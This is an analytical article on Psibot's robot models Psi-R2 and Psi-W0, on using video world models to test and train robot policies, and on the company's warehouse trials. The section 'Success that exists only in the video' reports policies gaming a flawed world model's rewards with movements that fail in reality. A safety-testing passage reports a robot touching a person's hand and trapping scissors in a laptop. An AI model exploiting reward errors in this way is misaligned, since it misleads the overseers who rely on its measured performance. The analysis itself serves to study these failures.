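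Kapoor and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that these tests were too similar to the training data. They trained Fast-WAM and a video-first model on DROID, a public collection of 95,000 robot recordings, using the same video generator for both. They then tested both models on a real robot in unfamiliar surroundings, with three tasks and 20 attempts at each. Fast-WAM succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for the video-first model. Fast-WAM sometimes handled the wrong object or stopped after missing a grasp. On LIBERO, where the tests resemble the training data, the two models' success rates were within about a percentage point of each other.

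The same researchers also built a compromise, iWAM, which runs the video generator once and passes its internal calculations to the part that chooses movements, without producing a finished video. It succeeded 85.0% of the time on the real robot. A policy may therefore need some information about a particular future, but not a finished video of it.

Other tests don't clearly support either side. In *Z-sight*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Fast-WAM completed 53.3% of tasks on a real humanoid robot, twice as many as π0.5. Guo and colleagues tested a model in simulation that combines a video generator with an image-and-text model. Generating the video while the robot worked raised its success rate under unfamiliar conditions only from 79.5% to 81.0% and more than doubled the computing time.

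The evidence is strongest for learning to predict video during training, which is also how Psi-R2 learns from much of its human data. Whether a robot should also generate video while it works seems to depend on how familiar the job is and what else the model has learned. A robot that assembles the same phone at the same bench could probably do without it, and would react faster, but a robot in a shop it has never seen might need it. Psibot could test this by training a version of Psi-R2 that skips video generation and comparing its success rate with the original's in both settings.

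## Psi-W0, the model that predicts what an action will do

Psi-R2 generates its own movements, so Psibot uses Psi-W0, its action-conditioned world model, to find out what a different movement would have done. Both models start from the same video generator, but Psi-W0 takes the planned movements as an input. In the notation used for Psi-R2, it estimates

p(frames | current image, instruction, actions)

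In the earlier example of the apple on the table, Psi-W0 should show the apple rising if the robot's fingers close around its middle (plan A), and rolling away if they close two centimetres to the left (plan B). Researchers call a prediction about a movement that nobody made a *counterfactual*.

### Why successes are not enough

On paper, Psi-R2 already contains the answer. It represents the joint probability of frames and actions, so dividing by the probability of the actions should give

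p(frames | image, instruction, actions) = p(frames, actions | image, instruction) ÷ p(actions | image, instruction)

Psi-R2 learned only from successful attempts, and none of them includes plan B. It therefore gives a near-zero probability to plan B and to every video that might follow from it. Dividing one near-zero probability by another gives no usable estimate of where the apple would roll.

Training a separate model on the same successes wouldn't solve the problem. The apple ends up in the hand in every example, so the model could learn to predict that result whatever the fingers did. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that if the data contain only one action from each starting point, a model can fit the outcomes without learning what a different action would do.

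They also observed this in tests with a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned a video model only on successful demonstrations, then gave it 30 sequences of movements that had failed. For 27 of them, its predictions looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one. *MiraBench* (2026) describes an even odder case, in which the instruction stated that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model's video showed a clean lift.

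### Psibot's added failures

Psibot trained Psi-W0 on the same kind of data as Psi-R2 and added about 30% failed trajectories. According to *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery*, the company collected some of these deliberately and got others during ordinary recording and while running its models. It also wants examples of movements with no clear purpose, because a policy that is still learning will make many of them.

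It isn't clear what the 30% is a share of. Psi-R2's human and robot data come to about 100,900 hours. If failed attempts last about as long as successful ones, adding 30% to that total would mean some 30,000 hours of failures, more than five times all the robot data Psibot reports. Most of those failures would have to be human, and skilled workers on a normal shift don't fail that often. If the 30% refers only to the robot data, the failures come to about 1,600 hours, which is more plausible.

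The kind of failure matters as well as the amount. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, kept the opening movements and then changed one thing, for example by loosening the grip, letting go early or tilting the wrist. They ran each altered version to check whether it failed, and trained a model on the results. Before this training, the model rated 80% of failed movements in a simulated test as likely successes. Afterwards, it rated between 30% and 43% that way, depending on the training run.

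They also compared these altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from a policy's ordinary runs. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model's average score was 0.124 higher for successful movements than for failed ones, compared with 0.014 higher after training on ordinary failures. The failures Psibot collects while running its models are probably ordinary ones. Its specially collected failures could be closer to the altered demonstrations, but the company doesn't describe them.

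Failure data can also make a model too pessimistic. In the same simulated test, the share of successful movements that the model scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, it mistook only 2.5% of failures for successes but scored 99% of successes as failures. Because one error rate can be low while the other is high, Psibot would need to publish both.

### A test bench made of video

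Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that 2,500 attempts with OpenVLA, an earlier robot policy, took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 430 attempts with each. At that pace, one comparison would take about 34 hours, and a company training new versions every week needs many comparisons.

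A world model can replace the robot in these tests:

1. Engineers take the first image of a recorded scene, such as an apple on a workbench, and give it to the policy with an instruction.
2. The policy generates a short series of movements.
3. The world model predicts the video that those movements would produce.
4. The policy receives the last predicted images as if they came from a camera, and generates its next movements.
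5. The loop continues until the task is over or time runs out, and then a judge decides whether the robot succeeded.

Psibot runs Psi-R2 this way in scenes from its human recordings to check whether the policy has learned the skill in each recording. The recordings cover thousands of tasks, far more than any laboratory could set up on tables. But a robot has presumably never attempted most of them, so for those tasks Psibot has no real result to compare with the prediction.

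### Who decides whether the robot succeeded?

A physics simulator stores the apple's height, but a video contains only pictures, so a person or an AI model has to watch it. Google DeepMind used people to do this in its tests of Gemini Robotics policies. Other groups give the video to a general-purpose AI model and ask, for example, whether the apple is on the plate.

These automatic judges also make mistakes. *RoboWorld* (2026) includes examples in which GPT-4o gave top or nearly top marks to videos where nothing in the scene had changed. Ma and colleagues trained a judge specifically for the job, using a scale from 0 to 3, and it gave the same score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. Its score was within one point of theirs for 99%, but one point can separate a right prediction from a wrong one, because a 2 means that the world model predicted the right outcome with flawed pictures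 and a 1 means that it predicted the wrong outcome.

Psibot doesn't say who or what judges Psi-R2's attempts. It also doesn't explain how it uses Psi-W0 to score the quality of recordings, beyond saying that the score relies on predicted video. The obvious method would be to feed a recorded movement into Psi-W0 and compare the prediction with the real footage. If the tracking software had placed the thumb a centimetre too far out, the predicted hand might drop an apple that the real hand had lifted, and the mismatch would expose the error. But a model biased towards success would show the apple rising anyway, so the bad recording would pass.

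### How well do these tests match reality?

Researchers usually measure several policies' success rates in predicted video and on a real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of rates. The correlation can be 1 even if the rates differ, because it measures how closely they fit a straight line. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time on the robot and 15%, 25% and 35% in the video, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is right, but every predicted rate is half the real one. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted rates don't always match real ones but that the rankings are still useful for improving policies.

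In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) aimed only to get the ranking right. They adapted an earlier Wan video generator for testing and compared it with more than 1,000 attempts on a real two-armed robot, with Google's Gemini 2.0 as the judge. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a larger test, with more than 1,600 real attempts and predictions from a robot version of Veo, the company's video generator.

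The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) is closest to Psibot's approach because it learned from human interactions and from failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) trained a world model on counterfactual examples and checked it against a physics simulator. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) put seven world models through harder tests, mostly in simulation.

| Study | Policies | Tests | Correlation of success rates | What matched |
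|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 5 tasks, real robot | 0.94, average of three tasks | Rankings, with few errors |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 5 tasks, real robot | 0.86 for one policy in altered scenes | Rankings, but predicted rates were too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 sessions per policy, real robots | 0.98 | Rankings, almost exactly |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | 3 tasks at two difficulty levels, simulator | 0.94, between rankings | Rankings, and rates to within 7 points on average |
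| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 20 tasks, simulator | 0.60 for the best of seven models | Differences between policies, loosely |

The last row is much worse than the others, and chance doesn't explain it. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies in the simulator a second time, the correlation with the first run was 0.94, while six of the seven world models scored 0.26 or less.

Part of the explanation may be that the tests for *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue* replayed movements the policies had already made, instead of letting the policies react to the predicted video. Recorded movements can reveal whether an earlier action worked. A robot that misses an apple usually reaches for it again, so a second reach in the world model's input strongly suggests that the first one failed. In the live loop that Zhang and colleagues used, the policy sees only the prediction,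 so if the video wrongly shows the apple in the robot's hand, the policy carries on as if it were there.

The choice of policies also matters. Three of the five in the WorldFailBench tests were versions of π0.5 that differed only in the amount of fine-tuning data, and small differences are harder to detect. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations. Psibot mainly needs to compare successive versions of Psi-R2, which is closer to the harder task of telling similar policies apart. It would also need accurate success rates, not just rankings, before promising a factory that a robot will succeed 95% of the time.

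### Looking for danger without a robot

Google DeepMind also used its test bench to test safety. The researchers had an image generator add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then ran a policy in the altered scenes. The robot in the video touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. When the researchers recreated the scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

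This is one of the best uses for a world model, because nobody wants to discover such behaviour on a real robot. A safe-looking video is much weaker evidence, since the prediction may be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a real robot suddenly raised both arms, and the predicted video of the same movement dissolved into coloured blocks. They treat such a collapse as a useful sign of danger. It may be, but it also means their model couldn't predict what the robot would do.

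### What goes wrong in the predictions

Contact causes many of the errors. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model reproduced a robot arm's movements well but did poorly at simulating realistic interaction with objects. In one of Google DeepMind's videos, a new object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Objects can also vanish, or merge and lose their identity as the video goes on.

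Force is even harder to predict, because Psi-W0 has to estimate an apple's weight and friction if it receives only joint positions and a picture. Psibot's touch recordings may help the model predict when contact occurs, but they can't provide the weight of an apple that no one lifts in the training data.

Many models also make tasks look easier than they are. Both of the world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so across three tasks, and Ma and colleagues saw the same tendency in several entries to a public competition. The effect on a test is easy to calculate. Suppose a model shows every real success correctly but turns a share *h* of the failures into successes. A policy with a real success rate of *s* will then appear to have a rate of

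*s* + *h* · (1 − *s*)

If *h* is 0.4, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 76% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 88% of the time. The ranking is still right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If *h* differs between the policies, the ranking can also be wrong. Google DeepMind's predicted rates were too low, so its model must have made more errors of the opposite kind, predicting failure when the real robot succeeded, perhaps by losing objects that the robot held.

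Zhang and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate differed sharply, then checked whether seven world models predicted the difference. In 95% of 420 comparisons, the predicted difference was too small. One policy always picked up a bottle turned to −60 degrees and always failed at −80 degrees. Four of the models predicted that the policy would do better at −80 degrees, one predicted no difference, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

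A world model can also predict a policy's success rate roughly correctly but be wrong about where the policy fails. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, one policy failed in 66% of simulated attempts while grasping the small block. One world model's videos showed it failing at that step only 6% of the time, and failing 46% of the time at a later step, placing the block. An engineer who relied on those videos would have worked on improving the placement instead of the grasp.

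### How small errors add up

Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so a mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose each step of a predicted video has a probability of 0.99 of being sound, meaning free of any error that would change the result. The probability that all 100 steps are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two-thirds of the videos would therefore contain at least one serious error. For 90% of them to have none, the probability of each step being sound would have to be about 0.999.

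The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. That probably isn't true of real errors, because once a predicted finger is in the wrong place, the following frames are likely to be wrong too. If that makes the errors cluster in a few bad videos, more than 37% of videos could be free of errors at the same average error rate. But frames tend to get worse as a video goes on, so 0.99 may be too high for the later steps.

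Ma and colleagues measured this decline over 40 seconds of video. With Wan2.2, the generator family that Psibot uses, the squared pixel error was about 2.7 times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. They improved a smaller Wan model by giving it a memory that kept the opening image and a summary of earlier frames. After 40 seconds, the smaller model was still more accurate than Wan2.2 had been at the start.

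The length of a prediction matters a great deal for Psibot's work. Google DeepMind's tests lasted eight seconds each, long enough to pick up an apple but not to assemble a phone. If 90% of eight-second predictions were sound and the errors were again independent, only about 21% of two-minute predictions would be sound.

### World models and physics simulators

The traditional alternative is a physics simulator. Engineers enter each object's shape, weight and friction, and the program uses the laws of mechanics to calculate forces and movements. The program keeps a record of every object, so a solid cup continues to exist and stays solid for as long as the simulation runs.

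Most of the work in simulation is in building the scenes. Google DeepMind's researchers say that making simulated images look enough like real camera images can take experts months. A world model needs only a photograph to start from, although someone has to train it first. That can take fairly little data when a good video generator already exists. Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on just 1,400 robot trajectories.

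Soft objects are the best argument for Psibot's decision to replace its simulator with Psi-W0. Cloth, plastic bags and liquids bend or flow in ways that are hard to describe with a few numbers, and Psibot says this is partly why it made the change. A video generator has been trained on many videos of bags crumpling, but it is less certain that it can predict how a particular bag will crumple under a particular robot's fingers.

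The evidence is mixed on whether world models are more accurate than simulators. On three tasks with cups and blocks, Li and colleagues' world model had an average correlation of 0.94 with real results, compared with 0.41 for a simulator called RoboTwin. They had adjusted RoboTwin's images to resemble their laboratory, but more work on the simulator might have narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues judged world models against a later version of RoboTwin, so their results show that the models disagree with a simulator but don't show that the simulator is closer to reality.

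A simulator may be the better choice for phone assembly, because the parts are mostly rigid, the manufacturer has exact digital designs for them, and a tenth of a millimetre can decide whether a cover fits. The case for Psi-W0 is stronger when the task is picking up bags in a warehouse. Psibot could also use both, checking Psi-W0 against a simulator on tasks the simulator handles well.

### What Psibot has not published about Psi-W0

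Psibot's technical post gives no measure of Psi-W0's accuracy. It contains no correlation with real success rates, no count of the failures that Psi-W0 mistakes for successes, and no comparison with other world models or with a simulator. It also omits how many seconds ahead Psi-W0 can predict and whether it has a memory of earlier frames.

Another missing detail is how the planned movements enter the model. Ma and colleagues tried several methods on one small video generator. When they drew the movements as an image lined up with the camera's view, the robot in the video followed its intended path about twice as accurately as when they supplied the movements as a separate list of codes. In *OSCAR* (2026), a drawn skeleton of the robot likewise matched real results better than two other formats. With a poor method, Psi-W0 could produce attractive videos that only loosely follow the plan.

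Psibot could answer most of these questions with one experiment. It could run six saved versions of Psi-R2 100 times each on a real robot and 100 times each in Psi-W0, then publish both sets of success rates and the share of real failures that Psi-W0 predicted. At the pace of the OpenVLA tests, the 600 real attempts would take one person about 24 hours.

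## Practising inside the world model

Software can convert a recording of a human hand picking up an apple into robot joint positions, but the converted movement often fails. Psibot corrects the movement by having Psi-R2, the model that controls the robot, practise the grasp in videos that Psi-W0 predicts. The company considers this conversion more fundamental than Psi-W0's other use, which is testing policies.

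### From a human grasp to a robot grasp

Retargeting often works by matching fingertips. Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, choose the robot's joint angles *q* at each moment to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (distance between human and robot fingertip)² + β · (change in *q* since the last moment)²

The first part brings each robot fingertip close to the matching human one. The second, weighted by β, discourages sudden jumps. Neither part accounts for the apple, so a movement can score well even if the robot drops it.

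If the converted angle at the base of the robot's forefinger is five degrees too open, the tip of a 9 cm finger will be about 8 mm short of the apple. When the thumb pushes from the other side, nothing pushes back, and the apple rolls away.

*From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* describes how Psibot deals with such errors:

1. Psi-R2 learns from the human recording and generates robot movements for the same grasp.
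2. Psi-W0 predicts the video that those movements would produce, with a robot's appearance and dynamics instead of a person's.
3. The system scores the attempt, by a rule that Psibot hasn't published.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Psi-R2 according to the score, and the practice continues.
5. Psibot selects the best new trajectories and adds them to the training data for both models.

The company says it can also introduce random variations in Psi-W0 to create new scenes, so one recording could lead to many different trajectories.

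In mathematical terms, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ·*r*₁ + γ²·*r*₂ + … + γᴴ·*r*ᴴ]

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*ᴴ are the rewards at the first step, the second step and the last step, *H*. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over many attempts, which differ because both the policy and the world model involve some randomness.

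Hong and Zhang set γ to 0.95. If the only reward is 1 point for lifting the apple, a success at step 20 is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a success at step 40 is worth about 0.13. Training therefore favours quick grasps. With γ = 1, *J* would be the success rate.

Psibot doesn't name the method it uses to raise *J*. A common one, GRPO, has the policy make several attempts from the same starting image and compares their scores. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Training makes movements with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the policy learns nothing. A policy therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve this way,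 and human recordings can get it to that point.

### The 2024 method

The approach predates Psibot's current models. *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) also used reinforcement learning to adapt human movements to robot hands, but its robots practised in a physics simulator. Psibot's co-founder, Chen Yuanpei, and its chief scientist, Yang Yaodong, both worked on the paper.

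They divided the work between two controllers. The high-level controller received the path that an object should follow, such as a laptop being lifted and put back, and generated movements for both wrists. It learned these from ARCTIC, a public collection of motion-capture recordings of people handling household objects. The low-level controller moved the fingers and could shift each wrist by up to 4 cm. It learned by trial and error in a simulator called Isaac Gym, with this reward at each step:

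*r* = exp(−(20 · rotation error + position error + 5 · hinge error))

The errors measure how far the object is from its intended path. The reward is 1 when the object follows the path exactly and approaches 0 as it strays. The formula doesn't include finger positions, so the robot could hold the object in whatever way suited its own hand.

The researchers compared their method with copying human hands directly and with reinforcement learning that had no human guidance. They measured the share of the object's path that the robot completed before the object strayed too far, for example by more than 5 cm. These are the averages across objects:

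| Method | Simulation, nine objects | Real robot, six objects |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human finger angles | 10% | not reported |
| Copying human fingertip positions | 16% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 21% | 18% |
| Human wrist movements, then reinforcement learning | 72% | 78% |

The simulated robot averaged 80% on the same six objects, and the real robot did only slightly worse.

Psibot now records every finger joint, but a 2024 result casts doubt on training robots with that data. When the researchers added a reward for matching human fingertips, the simulated average fell from 72% to 46%, and they concluded that human finger movements were unsuitable for training robot actions. The two approaches may be compatible, because Psibot uses finger movements as a starting point that later practice can correct, whereas the 2024 reward penalised the robot throughout training for departing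 from them. Finger data may also help in pre-training, since Zheng and colleagues' robot gripped tools too weakly without it.

With the 2024 method, the robot completed only about 41% of the path in simulation when handling scissors or a ketchup bottle. Each policy on the real robot handled one object along one path, and the object always started within 3 cm of the expected position. Hong and Zhang later tested the method on real hinged objects. It succeeded 70% of the time with objects from ARCTIC but never with everyday ones, such as a larger box. Their own method, which also predicts how the object should move, succeeded 70% of the time with the ARCTIC objects and 35% of the time with the everyday ones.

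Psibot has kept the basic idea but replaced most of the components. Psi-R2 replaces both controllers, camera images replace measurements of the object's position, and Psi-W0 replaces the simulator. Psibot therefore doesn't need to build a digital copy of every object, but it loses the simulator's exact record of the object's position, which made the 2024 reward easy to calculate.

Practice in generated video is also much slower. Hong and Zhang's simulator ran about 10,000 steps a second on one graphics card. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a world model from the same video generator as Psi-W0, and it produced 23 frames a second. The hardware may differ, but a gap of more than 400 times means the same amount of practice takes far more computing time.

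### Results on real robots

Several groups showed in 2026 that practice in predicted video can improve a real robot's performance. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned each task from about 50 successful demonstrations. They trained a world model on 35,000 simulated recordings, then adapted it to each real task with 80 to 100 trajectories, including many near misses.

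The policy practised in the world model's predictions. The researchers then ran the improved policy on the real robot, used its successes and failures to retrain the world model, and had the policy practise again. After two rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 13% to 50% at putting a cup on a plate, and from 27% to 53% at pushing a cube into a dustpan.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of robot arm, the precise Franka Panda and the less precise AgileX Piper. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extends the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks.

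| Work | Real tasks | Success before | Success after | Real data per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Placing a cup | 13% | 50% | 80–100 trajectories, plus attempts by the improved policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Pushing a cube | 27% | 53% | 80–100 trajectories, plus attempts by the improved policy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks, Franka | 51% | 80% | 25 demonstrations and 120 attempts |
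| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks, Piper | 16% | 29% | 50–75 demonstrations and 180–210 attempts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six tasks | 39% | 56% | 100 demonstrations and 120 attempts |

Each task had 20 or 30 test attempts, so the individual figures are rough, but all the averages moved in the same direction. Two other projects found similar gains. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that practice with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43% to 75%. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robot lifting a bottle got 10% of the way through the task on average before such practice, and 25% or 30% afterwards, depending on the world model.

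The main benefit is that the robot learns more from each real attempt. In a simulated comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave every method 2,500 attempts in the test environment per group of tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those attempts raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%, while using them to train a world model and then practising in its predictions raised it to 69.5%.

Unlimited practice in the actual environment still works better than practice in the world model. On two simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues' policy succeeded from random starting positions about 97% of the time after the former and 93% after the latter. A company with enough robots and time would therefore not need Psi-W0 for this purpose.

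These experiments only partly support Psibot's method. The robots in *World-VLA-Loop*, *WoVR* and *WoVR+* had simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands, and their policies learned from robot demonstrations, not human recordings. The world models were also trained on robots' attempts at the same tasks.

### Success that exists only in the video

Psi-W0 predicts the outcomes during practice, so training raises the predicted reward, which may differ from the real one. Suppose a firm grasp of the apple succeeds 70% of the time both on the robot and in the predicted video. Brushing the apple with one fingertip succeeds 10% of the time on the robot, but Psi-W0 wrongly shows the apple sticking to the finger in 90% of its predictions. Reinforcement learning will favour brushing, which raises the predicted success rate from 70% to 90% but lowers the real one to 10%.

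An error like this does limited harm in a test, because a policy that never brushes the apple won't run into it. But during training, the policy tries many variations and keeps whatever scores best, so it is likely to find the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues likewise note in their survey that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for improving them.

Liu and colleagues saw this happen in their cube task. After the first round of practice, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, where it couldn't push the cube properly. The world model hadn't learned what such a movement does, so the policy could earn rewards for it. Jiang and colleagues saw the same problem in their training curves, where success in the predicted video could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged.

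Misjudging whether an attempt succeeded can have the same effect, even when the video is right. Liu and colleagues trained their world model to predict success along with the frames, and its predictions were correct for 88%, 90% and 94% of attempts on three sets of tests. A general-purpose AI model given the same videos was correct for 84%, 58% and 84%. A policy trained using the general-purpose model's judgements could learn to produce videos that only look like success.

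### Making the practice more reliable

The simplest remedy is to keep predictions short, because errors accumulate as a predicted video gets longer. Jiang and colleagues started some practice attempts from recorded images taken just before the point where the policy usually failed. In their simulated tests, this raised the average success rate from 79.7% to 82.5%.

The effect was larger in a long task. Zhou and colleagues had a two-armed robot put a phone in a box, turn the lid over, pass it between its arms and close the box, which took about 70 seconds. In predictions that began at the start of the task, objects drifted or vanished, and the world model increasingly overestimated success in the later stages.

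The researchers divided the job into four stages and let the policy practise each one from real recorded images. The success rate rose from 30% to 75%, compared with 50% when the policy practised the whole job with a single reward at the end.

The 75% success rate depended on giving all four stages equal practice as well as keeping the predictions short. Before the extra practice, only seven of 20 real attempts reached the last stage. When the researchers kept the stages short but practised each one only as often as the policy would normally reach it, success was 20%, because the robot rarely managed to close the lid. Each figure is based on 20 attempts, but the contrast is large. This is the closest published experiment to the packaging work that Psibot wants its robots to do.

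Researchers can also keep the policy from trying movements that the world model is unlikely to predict. A policy needs some random variation to discover better movements, but Zhou and colleagues found that varying the movement independently at each moment made the robot jitter, which can make the predictions worse. They instead shifted a whole chunk of movements in the same direction. On a simulated bottle task, success rose from 71% to 92% with these smoother variations, but only to 74% with independent ones. Psi-R2 generates its movements by a similar process, so Psibot may face the same choice.

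Another approach is to penalise uncertainty. Engineers could train several world models and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − κ · disagreement

where κ sets the size of the penalty. If one model shows the apple sticking to the finger and the others show it rolling away, the brush earns less. Running several large video models would be expensive, though, and models trained on the same data may make the same mistake and agree on it. Zhou and colleagues mention a related method that reduces rewards from unrealistic predictions, but they don't measure how much it helps. The evidence for short predictions is therefore stronger.

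Collecting more data from the improved policy helps more than collecting it from the original one. Jiang and colleagues' simulated policy reached 75.8% when its world model was trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The improved policy's attempts gave the world model examples of the movements that the policy had started to make.

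*WorldSample* (2026) combines generated data with continued practice on a real robot. The average success rate was 82%, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, which learns on the real robot with human help, and 69% for WMPO, an earlier method that practises in a world model. But the robot has to keep working throughout, so this is less convenient than practising only in video.

The failures that matter most in training a world model are those that look almost like successes. When Liu and colleagues left these near misses out, the share of the model's videos that showed the right outcome fell from about 90% to between 54% and 66%. After they retrained the world model on new successes and failures, a second round of practice raised the policy's success rate from 37% to 50% on the cup task and from 40% to 53% on the cube task. The policy restarted from its original version in that round, so the improvement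 came from the better world model and not simply from more practice. Each gain is only four more successes in 30 attempts, but the policy also stopped moving in front of the cube.

Psibot trains Psi-W0 on failures, but it hasn't said how often it adds the newest policy's mistakes to the training data, whether it keeps predictions short, or whether it penalizes uncertainty.

### Can the loop feed itself?

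Psibot calls its system a self-sustaining data flywheel, in which better models generate better trajectories, which improve the models. The 2024 method included a small version of this loop. It varied objects' starting positions, intended paths and size (by up to 10%), and added the robot's successful trajectories to the high-level controller's training data. This raised the average completion rate by about 17 points in tests of generalisation. But a physics simulator checked those successes, whereas Psibot's new loop relies on video from a model that is part of the loop.

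Generated video can still provide useful training data. Zhou and colleagues kept 480 successful trajectories from their world model and 401 from the simulated test environment, then trained a policy on both. The success rate rose from 71% to 91% on a fixed set of starting positions, but only from 73% to 77% on random ones. They didn't train a policy on the 401 alone, so it's unclear how much the generated trajectories helped. Their filter also accepted 94% of the generated attempts but only 80% of those from the test environment, which may mean that the world model produced too many successes.

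Psibot's own test was more demanding, because converted human recordings had to replace the robot data in post-training. The recordings worked well for simple grasping but not for phone assembly or box insertion. The post gives no figures for those two jobs, but the English version calls success "relatively low", while the Chinese version says only that there was room for improvement.

This pattern is what a generous world model would produce. Suppose a policy really succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, and Psi-W0 shows a share *h* of the failures as successes. If Psibot keeps every attempt that appears to succeed, the share of those trajectories that would really work is

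*s* ÷ (*s* + *h* · (1 − *s*))

Suppose *h* is 0.4, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues measured even after training a model to recognise failures. About 91% of the selected trajectories would work for an easy task with *s* = 0.8, but only about 38% would for a hard one with *s* = 0.2. The loop would therefore supply mostly bad data for the tasks where the robot needs the most help. Training Psi-W0 on the bad trajectories could also reinforce the mistakes that led to their selection.

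The video may also be too coarse for phone assembly. The generator behind Psi-W0 produces 480p video, which is 480 pixels high. If the camera's view spans 48 cm of the workbench from top to bottom, each pixel represents a millimetre. A phone cover that is a tenth of a millimetre out of place would look almost the same as one that fits, so the video might not show which movement to reward. A close-up camera would help, but Psibot doesn't describe its camera set-up.

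The company acknowledges that the conversion needs more work, but considers training on human data alone essential to making robots commercial. Its most precise tasks still depend on real robot demonstrations, which the loop can't yet replace. Collecting fewer than 100 trajectories per task is manageable for a factory that needs one job done thousands of times a day, but the work adds up for a company that wants its robots to learn thousands of jobs.

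Checking the world model also takes real attempts. Zhou and colleagues ran 120 for each combination of task and policy to compare their world model's predictions with reality. If Psibot did the same with one policy on each of the 4,821 tasks in its human recordings, it would need about 580,000 attempts. At 2.4 minutes each, the pace of the OpenVLA tests, these would take about 23,000 hours, more than four times the total hours of robot data used for Psi-R2. Psibot could test a smaller set of tasks and hope that Psi-W0 is accurate on the rest. Robots working for customers could also supply many of the attempts, if Psibot records their failures as well as their successes.

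## Robots at work in warehouses and factories

Psibot says its robots already work in clothing warehouses, where they scan barcodes and sort many kinds of product. Hu treats these jobs as early pilots that haven't yet led to large deployments or meaningful revenue. Gasgoo reports that Psibot completed small-scale trials in clients' warehouses and made sorting more efficient, but doesn't name the clients or say how much efficiency improved.

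### Trials with unnamed customers

Companies usually test a robot in a proof of concept (POC) before buying it in quantity. The customer may pay for the trial, but a POC mainly shows the customer's interest. Psibot dates its first POC contracts with leading customers to January 2025. In its July 2025 catalogue, it said it had begun POC work with several leading logistics and industrial companies, and its July 2026 manual repeats that sentence word for word.

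In July, Psibot's founder said the company was testing its systems at a big Chinese logistics firm and a major maker of fibre-optic cable, according to The Next Web. Psibot names neither company, though the cable maker may be its shareholder YOFC. These are also trials, and the reports don't describe what the robots do at either site.

Psibot prepared the 2026 manual for the World Robot Conference, which ran in Beijing from 19 to 23 August and drew more than 300 exhibitors from 26 countries, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026). The manual is sales material, and a robot doing warehouse work on an exhibition stand is giving a demonstration. An exhibitor at a logistics fair in the autumn told Lü Qian that many of the moving robots there might be running on remote control or conventional software (*仓库里的机器人工友AI比重提升了，但还无法连续上夜班*, 2026).

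TechNode reports that part of Psibot's August funding will pay for deployments in advanced manufacturing as well as logistics, and its new shareholders Lens and Tuopu have promised to provide work sites. None of these accounts mentions a customer that tried the robots and then ordered more.

### Why Psibot started with warehouses

Warehouses have a steady supply of work that still depends on human hands, whereas Psibot saw homes as too unpredictable and traditional factories as too reluctant to share their data. Zhu Xiaoping, who runs the logistics business of the robotics company Dexmal (原力灵机), told Lü that conventional machines already handle storage, transport and conveyor sorting well. Picking, unpacking and loading remain difficult. A conventional robot arm may need a new gripper whenever a supplier changes its packaging, but a robot with a good enough model could adapt to a new kind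 of bag.

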